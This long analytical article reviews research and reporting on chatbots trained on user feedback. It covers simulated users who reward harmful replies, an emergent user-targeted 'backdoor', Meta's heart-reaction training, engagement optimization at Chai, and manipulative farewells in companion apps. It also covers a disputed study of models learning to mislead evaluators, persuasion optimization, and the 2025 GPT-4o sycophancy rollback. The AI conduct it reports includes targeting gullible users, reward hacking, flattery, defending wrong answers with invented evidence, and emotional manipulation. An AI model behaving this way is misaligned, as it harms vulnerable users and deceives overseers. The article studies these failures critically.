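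These updates all change the same weights, so learning to encourage one gambler may at first make the chatbot more encouraging to everyone. But the other users then give low ratings, which reduce the behavior in conversations like theirs. If the model can tell the two groups apart, it can end up harming users like the gambler while staying honest with the rest.

The share of gameable users still affects how many examples the model gets. The researchers' post argues that the absolute number of examples probably matters more than the share, just as a language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about the city. If a popular chatbot collected a million rated conversations and 2% were with gameable users, the model would get 20,000 examples.

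A company that trained only on the conversations with the most extreme ratings could give the minority of gameable users even more weight. About three out of 160 conversations would be with gameable users. If the company trained on the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated conversations, and all three were among them, they would make up 15% of the training examples.

### How sure does the model have to be?

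Targeting increases reward only if the model can identify gameable users well enough. Let p be the probability that a user is gameable, given the conversation. With the same invented rewards, a harmful reply has a higher expected reward than an honest one when 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.6, or when p is above about 57%.

When half of all users are gameable, a cue that is a third more common among them is enough to reach that threshold. When only 2% are gameable, the cue has to be about 65 times as common among them as among other users. The 2% result relied on explicit character traits, and the tests with subtle cues used a population that was half gameable, so the results don't show whether a model would learn to target a rare group from subtle cues.

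A model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate it, so it can't single out the gameable ones. With the same rewards as above, harmful replies would then earn more reward on average only if more than 57% of annotators were gameable. Training on their ratings can still reward tactics that work on most of them, such as a convincing error in a calculation that few would check.

This protection depends on keeping the annotators anonymous to the model. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll warned that any memory of specific users or annotators would let a model exploit their weaknesses.

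### A backdoor that nobody planted

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when a certain cue appears. An attacker might create one by adding training examples that pair a secret phrase with harmful replies. The model then behaves normally in tests that don't include the phrase. Williams and colleagues point out that their chatbot behaved conditionally in the same way, with the user's traits as the cue, although no attacker had planted the behavior.

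This helps explain why standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harm. According to the researchers' post, scores on these tests rose slightly when all therapy users were gameable, but didn't change when only some were. A chatbot that harms only some users can therefore look safer in tests than it is for those users.

Personalization works in much the same way. A chatbot that leaves meat out of recipes for vegetarians also changes its behavior in response to a cue, and it may have learned to do so from ratings. The vegetarian benefits and the gullible user doesn't, but a thumbs up alone can't show that difference. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to get worse if companies train separate add-on weights for each user, since the model would no longer have to work out what kind of person it was talking to.

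### What real users reveal

Real users reveal a lot about their character through how they phrase questions and what they have said before. A reward model can use some of this information too. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict heart reactions from the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply and up to ten turns of conversation history. It could therefore learn that the same reply earns a heart from one kind of user and not from another. A reward model that received only the reply could not reward targeting in this way.

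Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied how real conversation histories affect models' replies. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave these histories, or memory profiles based on them, to several models and asked for new replies.

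On requests for personal advice, memory profiles increased overly agreeable replies by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when given the full conversations but did not change significantly when given the profiles. It also became 15% more agreeable when given synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, so some of the effect may come from the presence of any long conversation.

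The political results show more clearly that models use what they can infer about a person. Participants judged that GPT-4.1 Mini understood their political views at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. The models' explanations of political topics reflected users' views more strongly only when the models had inferred those views accurately.

Memory software may make such inferences easier. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy when models used three memory systems than when they were simply given the earlier conversations. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from a conversation, possibly because extraction turns a long, mixed record into a few clear statements about a person, like the notes in the therapy experiment. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for another memory problem, in which the assistant agrees with a user about a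 past event that its memory doesn't contain.

People also tell chatbots directly about their own weaknesses. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes a test of whether assistants exploit these disclosures, which compares customers who disclose a weakness with matched customers who say the opposite. The company's hidden instructions set the assistant's goal, so any targeting in this test would come from a prompt and not from user feedback.

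### From preference data to personalization

The most detailed study of these questions is *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta. It counted agreement as sycophancy only when the agreement was inappropriate, such as when a model endorsed a false claim.

The first analysis covered which replies people preferred in three existing datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on replies to their own prompts, users preferred the more agreeable reply in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. The rest were ties. This gap of 8.6 percentage points grew to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable reply, by 2.3 points. This difference fits the idea that users reward unwarranted agreement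 more than annotators do, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions.

The preference for agreeable replies was also stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement. A model could learn to exploit this pattern, because users show this attitude in what they write. The 14 models in the study already agreed inappropriately more often with such users, at an average rate of 34.2% when the user signaled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user signaled a lot. However, these were finished models, and they could have learned from human writing, without any user feedback, to avoid arguments with defensive people.

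The researchers then added a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the increase depended on the profile matching the user. When a long conversation separated the profile from the question, the increase shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points.

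The users in this part were synthetic, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect the effects to be smaller with real people, whose preferences are less obvious. They also trained a small model using an AI judge. After training, inappropriate agreement was about three points higher when the judge's instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness than when they emphasized the opposite. This shows that a well-meant reward can increase sycophancy, although the researchers deliberately chose values likely to have this effect. They did not test whether the model learned to target particular users.

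No controlled study has yet shown a chatbot learning from real users' feedback to target gullible people. Williams and colleagues trained their chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Jain and colleagues used real people's conversations but did not train the models on those people's reactions.

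## What happens when the feedback comes from real people?

At Meta, Han and colleagues trained three versions of the Meta AI chatbot on real users' reactions and tested them on the public. The versions differed only in how strongly the training rewarded heart reactions. Those trained for hearts received more of them, became warmer in tone, and started saying goodbye for no reason.

### Why Meta chose hearts

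Meta AI users can mark a reply with a heart by pressing and holding it. Meta chose this signal because it is clearly positive and common enough to train on, even though only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. To check that hearts also track long-term satisfaction, Han and colleagues looked at which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A ten-percentage-point higher share of first-day replies marked with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down.

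The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but the result is still a correlation. Someone who likes the chatbot will probably give more hearts and also come back more often. So training a chatbot to earn hearts may not bring more people back, and the paper gives no retention figures for the versions that Meta trained this way.

The reward model learned from a million examples, each labeled with whether the reply had received a heart. The researchers raised the share of replies with hearts to 10%, far above the natural rate. When given two new replies, one with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from recognizing conversations in which people tend to give hearts regardless of what the chatbot writes.

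Han and colleagues found two weaknesses in the reward model. It was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so they considered it useful only for tone and style. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the data barely helped, so they left these examples in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them.

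Even so, the model was very good at predicting hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score it gave each version on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. The paper suggests using the score, alongside other checks, to block the release of versions that would earn fewer hearts. A company that did this would be training the chatbot to earn hearts and also choosing which versions to release partly by how many hearts they were likely to earn.

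### The live test

The chatbot started as a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. During training, it wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. The score combined the heart model with two reward models based on annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and one for safety (0.3). The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot, with a weight on hearts of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then randomly assigned users to the versions and counted hearts over at least a million prompts per version.

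| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% (+9.7%) | 0.128% (+28%) |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% interval for the 28% increase in hearts runs from about 19% to 37%, and the interval for the 9.7% increase runs from about 1% to 19%. The real uncertainty is greater because both intervals treat every prompt as independent, although one person may send many. The 28% increase is probably real, but the 9.7% increase is less certain.

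The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of such a score is arbitrary. By the formula for reward models given earlier, a gap of 0.25 between two replies' scores means annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time. The most heavily optimized version was therefore somewhat less helpful, but most people might not notice the difference in a single conversation.

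Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people had also given the most hearts before and where a warmer tone is most likely to be welcome.

### Is a needless goodbye manipulation?

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times and gets a cheerful farewell each time.

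Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. It looks more like a surface trick than manipulation, because users can see the farewell, the harm is mostly annoyance, and the chatbot is copying a feature of successful conversations rather than changing what anyone believes or wants.

The goodbyes probably contributed little to the 28% increase in hearts. The most heavily optimized version used "bye" in about two more replies per hundred. If replies with "bye" were still twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the live test, the additional goodbyes would raise the number of hearts by only about 2%.

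The most likely source is the change in tone. Replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. In one of the paper's comparisons, a user says they are having a bad day. The original chatbot ends its reply by asking what is bothering them. The reply with the higher heart score leaves out that question and adds a reassurance that tough times are temporary and a list of resources.

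This is closer to manipulation, since a warm reply can affect how people feel when they rate it. But warmth alone isn't harmful, and many people want it. It matters more whether the chatbot also became more willing to endorse bad plans or false beliefs, particularly with lonely or dependent users, which the researchers didn't report testing. Their reward model distinguished facts from errors so poorly that it could hardly have discouraged false but warm replies.

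Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, contrary to the common fear that a chatbot trained on user feedback will try to keep people talking. Meta had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with user retention, but training for them produced a chatbot that tended to end conversations. The paper raises the concern that this could affect long-term engagement.

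### Rewarding people for staying

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots playing friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company optimized these chatbots for longer conversations and higher retention. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is tiny by current standards. The company had trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it dull.

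A reply was labeled engaging if the user then sent enough further messages, and unsatisfactory if the user pressed a button to get a different reply. The company also tried star ratings, but about 84% were the maximum four stars, and reward models based on them lengthened conversations by less than 10%.

Chai used its reward model without retraining the chatbot. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. For 30 days, the company compared user retention under three reward models with retention in a version of the app that had none, using separate groups of new users. It reports at least 10,000 users per group.

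| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, and the retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. In a separate test, a reward model trained on 12 million examples of whether people continued the conversation made conversations 51% longer. The abstract gives a maximum increase of 70%.

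The signal that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. A reply can prompt another message without making the user want to return the next day. An angry response also counts as continuing the conversation, which may be why it helped to add requests for a different reply as a signal.

Irvine and colleagues measured how users behaved but did not analyze what the selected replies said. Their results show that even a crude system could raise retention considerably by learning from user behavior, but not whether it did so with better stories or by making people feel guilty about leaving. The next step they outlined was to keep retraining both the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations. That would have allowed small changes to build up over many rounds, as happened in the experiments with simulated users.

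### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

Two years later, outside researchers studied the moment when users say goodbye to Chai's app and five others (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 2025). In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell, and people were more likely to say one after a long conversation. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025) that a farewell shows that the user is about to leave, which is tempting for a company that earns money from engagement.

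For the audit, GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 of each app's replies to these farewells, 1,200 in all. Two researchers independently checked the replies for six manipulative tactics, including suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, claiming to need the user, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing physical restraint.

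The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. It was zero for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average without Flourish. Across all 1,200 replies, the rate was about 31%.

The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and sent a farewell. They then received either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. After the polite goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages. After "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" they sent 0.93, and after "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" they sent 3.60. People stayed out of curiosity or to object, and the researchers found no sign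 that they stayed because they enjoyed the conversation. In a sample of the conversations that continued, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

The participants were paid and had to send the farewell when told to, so someone who actually needed to leave might react differently. But the experiment is good evidence that these replies can delay people who have said they are leaving.

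De Freitas and colleagues don't show why the apps produce these replies, and they leave that question for future research. A company might have trained its model for engagement or instructed it to keep users talking. The model might also be imitating fiction. A reply in which the companion grabs the user's arm reads like a line from a romance novel, and on three of the apps the researchers talked to popular characters, some of whom may have been written to be possessive. Flourish avoids such replies, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways for the comparison to show what causes them.

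The mix of tactics is weak evidence that the companies did not strongly optimize replies to farewells for further messages. If they had, the most effective tactic should be common. Hinting at something the user would miss was by far the most effective tactic in the experiment, yet it made up only 15.5% of the manipulative replies. Claims of emotional need were the least effective and made up 21%. Chai, whose earlier optimization for engagement is documented, also had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics. However, the experiment tested only one wording of each tactic on strangers, and people who have used a companion for months may react differently to neediness.

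The experiment suggests how different rewards would change these replies, whatever their origin. A reward for further messages, like the one at Chai, would favor a hook over a polite goodbye. It would even favor the needy reply, since users who protest are still sending messages. A reward for hearts would probably favor the polite goodbye. The same chatbot could therefore learn opposite habits depending on which user behavior the company rewards.

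Optimizing for retention might remove the crudest tactics and leave the subtle ones. In another experiment, people read a farewell exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the reply about grabbing the user's arm, and 43 after the reply hinting at something more to say. In an interview with Karpas (2026, *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*), De Freitas said that people are not very good at detecting this last tactic. Participants in the experiment did rate it as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply, but that didn't make them want to leave the app.

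### Do people's judgments reward convincing errors?

Making a conversation longer is different from making someone believe something false, which is what the booking assistant did. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training a model for approval made its errors harder for real people to spot. Other researchers have since found serious faults in the experiments.

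The study used two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators, many of whom worked as teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

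For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and another on a reward learned from users' votes in Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests, which stood in for a hurried human check.

| Training reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
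|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained models defended wrong answers by inventing more convincing evidence and making more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed evaluators' tests more often. Evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the original ones, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

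In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that much of the reported effect may be due to major bugs, which they say made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. The full critique discusses problems in all three setups. When they corrected and reran one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that Wen defended the setup as realistic, but the commenter was not convinced.

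Carroll also worked on the experiments with simulated users, and the critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their objection to this particular evidence is strong, because a model trained on a broken reward may learn to mislead people in ways that a working reward would not encourage. Until someone repeats the other experiments with the bugs fixed, the figures in the table are weak evidence about ordinary training.

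Even without the bugs, the study would provide only limited evidence about user feedback. The evaluators' judgments were not used in training, and the programming reward involved no human ratings. The Chatbot Arena votes come closest to user feedback.

### When the reward is a changed mind

A reward can also be based directly on how much people's opinions change. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) tested this in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. Because the chatbots were told to persuade, the study can't show manipulation emerging without such an instruction, but it does show how much optimization adds to the instruction's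 effect.

The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect, much as Chai's app did for engagement. They also trained the chatbot to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The effects below are in percentage points. The first two rows are averages for a small and a large Llama model.

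| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | Up to 16 points lower in the examples given |

Selection therefore added about as much as a well-chosen instruction. It raised the small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Selection added only about 0.6 points on average for models that their developers had already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may have been too similar for the reward model's selection to make much difference.

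The loss of accuracy seems to be a side effect. The most persuasive chatbots made more factual claims, and more of those claims were false. But when the researchers told the large Llama model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. The false claims in El and Zou's sales pitches may have been a side effect too.

Personal information about participants, such as age, party and prior opinion, added only 0.43 points on average. This is compatible with the experiments in which chatbots learned to target gullible users. Those users differed in which replies they rewarded, while this study measured how much a political argument gained from personal information.

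The largest effect of training in the study was the difference between two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which the researchers assumed to be the same size. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower. The difference presumably comes from OpenAI's post-training in the months before the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT conspicuously sycophantic. Ordinary product development had changed persuasiveness more than deliberate selection for it did, but outsiders can't tell whether user feedback contributed.

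## How did user approval shape the ChatGPT update of April 2025?

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company began a full rollback three days later. Meta had tested its heart reactions in a controlled experiment and published the measurements, but outsiders know about OpenAI's update only from the company's two explanations and from journalists. According to these accounts, OpenAI used user approval first as a reward in training and then as a reason to release this version.

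### How HH won

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different recipe for improving science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. The company kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested them on some users. A version that staff called HH won. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

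By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Turley recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered.

HH still had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language, but OpenAI released it.

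Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a more worrying exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

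Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the written instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring GG, the version from late March. The rollback took about 24 hours.

### A new reward and a biased choice

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. OpenAI already combined several rewards in training, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

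An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can together favor flattery. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.5 lower than an honest one under the old rewards, and two changes to training each shift the comparison by 0.3 in favor of flattery. With either change alone, the flattering reply still scores 0.2 lower, so training makes it rarer, but with both it scores 0.1 higher and becomes more common. By the formula given earlier, with β = 0.1, training to the optimum divides the odds of flattery by about 148 with neither change and by about 7 with one, but multiplies them by about 2.7 with both.

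OpenAI's procedure fits this pattern. Its engineers test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model and then evaluate that model. Each adjustment in the April update had looked beneficial on its own.

The second route was the choice between finished versions. Krueger and colleagues had shown in simulations that such selection can favor behavior that training alone would not. A single choice among a few versions is too crude to teach a model to flatter, but HH had already learned to flatter in training, so users only had to prefer it in the A/B test.

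A model trained to get thumbs up should also do well in an A/B test that counts them, whether or not its replies are better for people, so the test was not an independent check on the new reward. It isn't clear from the accounts whether the other finalists were trained with the same reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of HH's flattery came from the reward and how much from choosing HH over the other finalists.

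### How sure is the cause?

OpenAI's early assessment was that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, changes to how the model used memory, and fresher data each "may have played a part" in the update's sycophancy. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite account in the Times. They report that OpenAI's teams examined what had gone into HH and concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. That is plausible, and users do sometimes favor agreeable replies, as OpenAI concedes. OpenAI has not published the most direct evidence, which would be a comparison between HH and a version trained the same way but without the thumbs reward.

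User approval had probably been shaping GPT-4o for some time. In the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe an internal shift toward user feedback that helped make the model so sycophantic. The blogger ziyunli, in a post of the same title, quotes further passages in which people involved in the training describe a method that staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization." It used the choices users made in side-by-side comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but the model later proved very popular. Some employees warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

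The system prompt may have contributed too. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt used with the update, which included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe." If the claim is correct, OpenAI had asked for part of the behavior, though not for praise of bad business ideas. OpenAI says that its emergency change to the prompt relieved much of the problem, but this doesn't show that the prompt caused it, since instructions can also suppress behavior learned in training.

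### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs before any user sees a model, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users rather than on flattery of ordinary ones. OpenAI was also working on tests for deception, but it had mainly used those to track progress over time.

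None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to the Times.

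The A/B test measured what users liked, and flattery raises such measures. A high score could therefore have meant that the assistant was more useful or that it was more flattering, although a low score would have been informative.

OpenAI writes that the expert testers who had talked with the model did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. OpenAI says that it had to weigh subjective doubts against good numbers, and that it was wrong to choose the numbers.

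It is less clear why people in the A/B test liked a model that drew so much ridicule within a weekend. The complaints came from the most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Flattery may also lose its appeal when people compare the responses they get. Someone who is told that an idea is brilliant may believe it until others post screenshots of the same praise for worse ideas. People in a small test have little opportunity to make that comparison.

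### The version that came back

The rollback restored GG, an earlier version of ChatGPT that had the same problem. Altman had written on X that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying," and GG was one of those updates. According to the Times, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved at mathematics, science and coding. GG may also be the March 2025 version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues found more persuasive and less accurate than its predecessor.

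If the thumbs reward was new in HH, it can't explain why GG was sycophantic. OpenAI's posts leave some doubt about how new it was. The second calls it an additional signal, while the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs feedback as something the company routinely uses to teach its models. The earlier use of side-by-side preferences could explain GG's sycophancy, but so could the Model Behavior team's deliberate work on tone, which over the years had helped change ChatGPT's voice from cautious and robotic to that of a warm friend.

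The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. It tells the story of Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. Other users became convinced that they lived in a simulation or had discovered world-changing mathematics.

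These cases are good evidence that ChatGPT gave dangerous replies to vulnerable people. They don't establish that training on user feedback caused the harm, which would require showing both that feedback made the replies more dangerous and that the people would otherwise have been better off. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025, and many of them will have a crisis in any given month. Journalists also find cases through families, lawyers and emails, so the number of reported cases is weak evidence of how common the crises were or whether they became more frequent with HH or GG. Some of the conversations began before HH. Conversation length is another possible cause. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which might happen even in a model that was never trained on thumbs-up ratings.

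OpenAI had randomly given users different versions, so it could have compared them, but it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. When it did so after August, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. A company would need roughly 110,000 users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in such a rate. That is a small share of ChatGPT's audience, though an A/B test that ends after a few days might miss harm that builds up over months.

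### What OpenAI changed

In its second post, OpenAI promised to include sycophancy evaluations in its deployment process and to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try new versions early. In its first post, OpenAI had promised to revise how it used feedback, so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." It did not specify how it would measure long-term satisfaction or how much weight it would still give to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

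The next default model, GPT-5, was released in August 2025, and it was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users soon after replacing it. When it announced that the model would be permanently retired from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said their feedback had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates users' attachment to the model, because by then they had to pay at least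 $20 a month and select it from a submenu for every new chat. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm hard to contain.

Users resisted the decision. The #keep4o movement called it a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people trying to recreate the model. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analyzed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week in August when GPT-4o first disappeared. Over 33% of the posts described the model as more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion, according to the Free Press Journal.

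The protests are also a form of user feedback, and they are as hard to interpret as a thumbs up. Many of these people may have valued a warm assistant that helped them write. Some may have come to want GPT-4o's particular warmth because they had received it every day for months. As with the recommender systems, posts on X aren't enough to distinguish these cases, because we would need to know what the same people would have wanted if they had been using a different model.

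### Do return visits show that a chatbot is useful?

OpenAI kept setting usage goals. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange," telling employees that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included the goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" and asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals." Schechner and colleagues report that Altman thought the company had mitigated the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from such training. The earlier training had increased the number of daily users, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

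OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to," and described the aim as healthy engagement. This defense has some merit, since people have alternatives and tend to abandon software that wastes their time. A return visit also comes after the user has had a chance to find out whether earlier advice worked, so a single lie should be less likely to earn a return visit than a thumbs up.

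Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, takes the opposite view and believes some of the harm was foreseen. "Training chatbots to engage with people and keep them coming back presented risks," she told the Times. As early as 2020, she was alarmed by how people in distress trusted the company's technology. That year, users of the companion app Replika were relying on it to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Such people come back often, so they look especially satisfied when satisfaction is measured by visits.

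OpenAI's own research gives this objection some support. The company and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This shows that usage is an unreliable sign of how well someone is doing, though not that heavy use was bad for them, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more.

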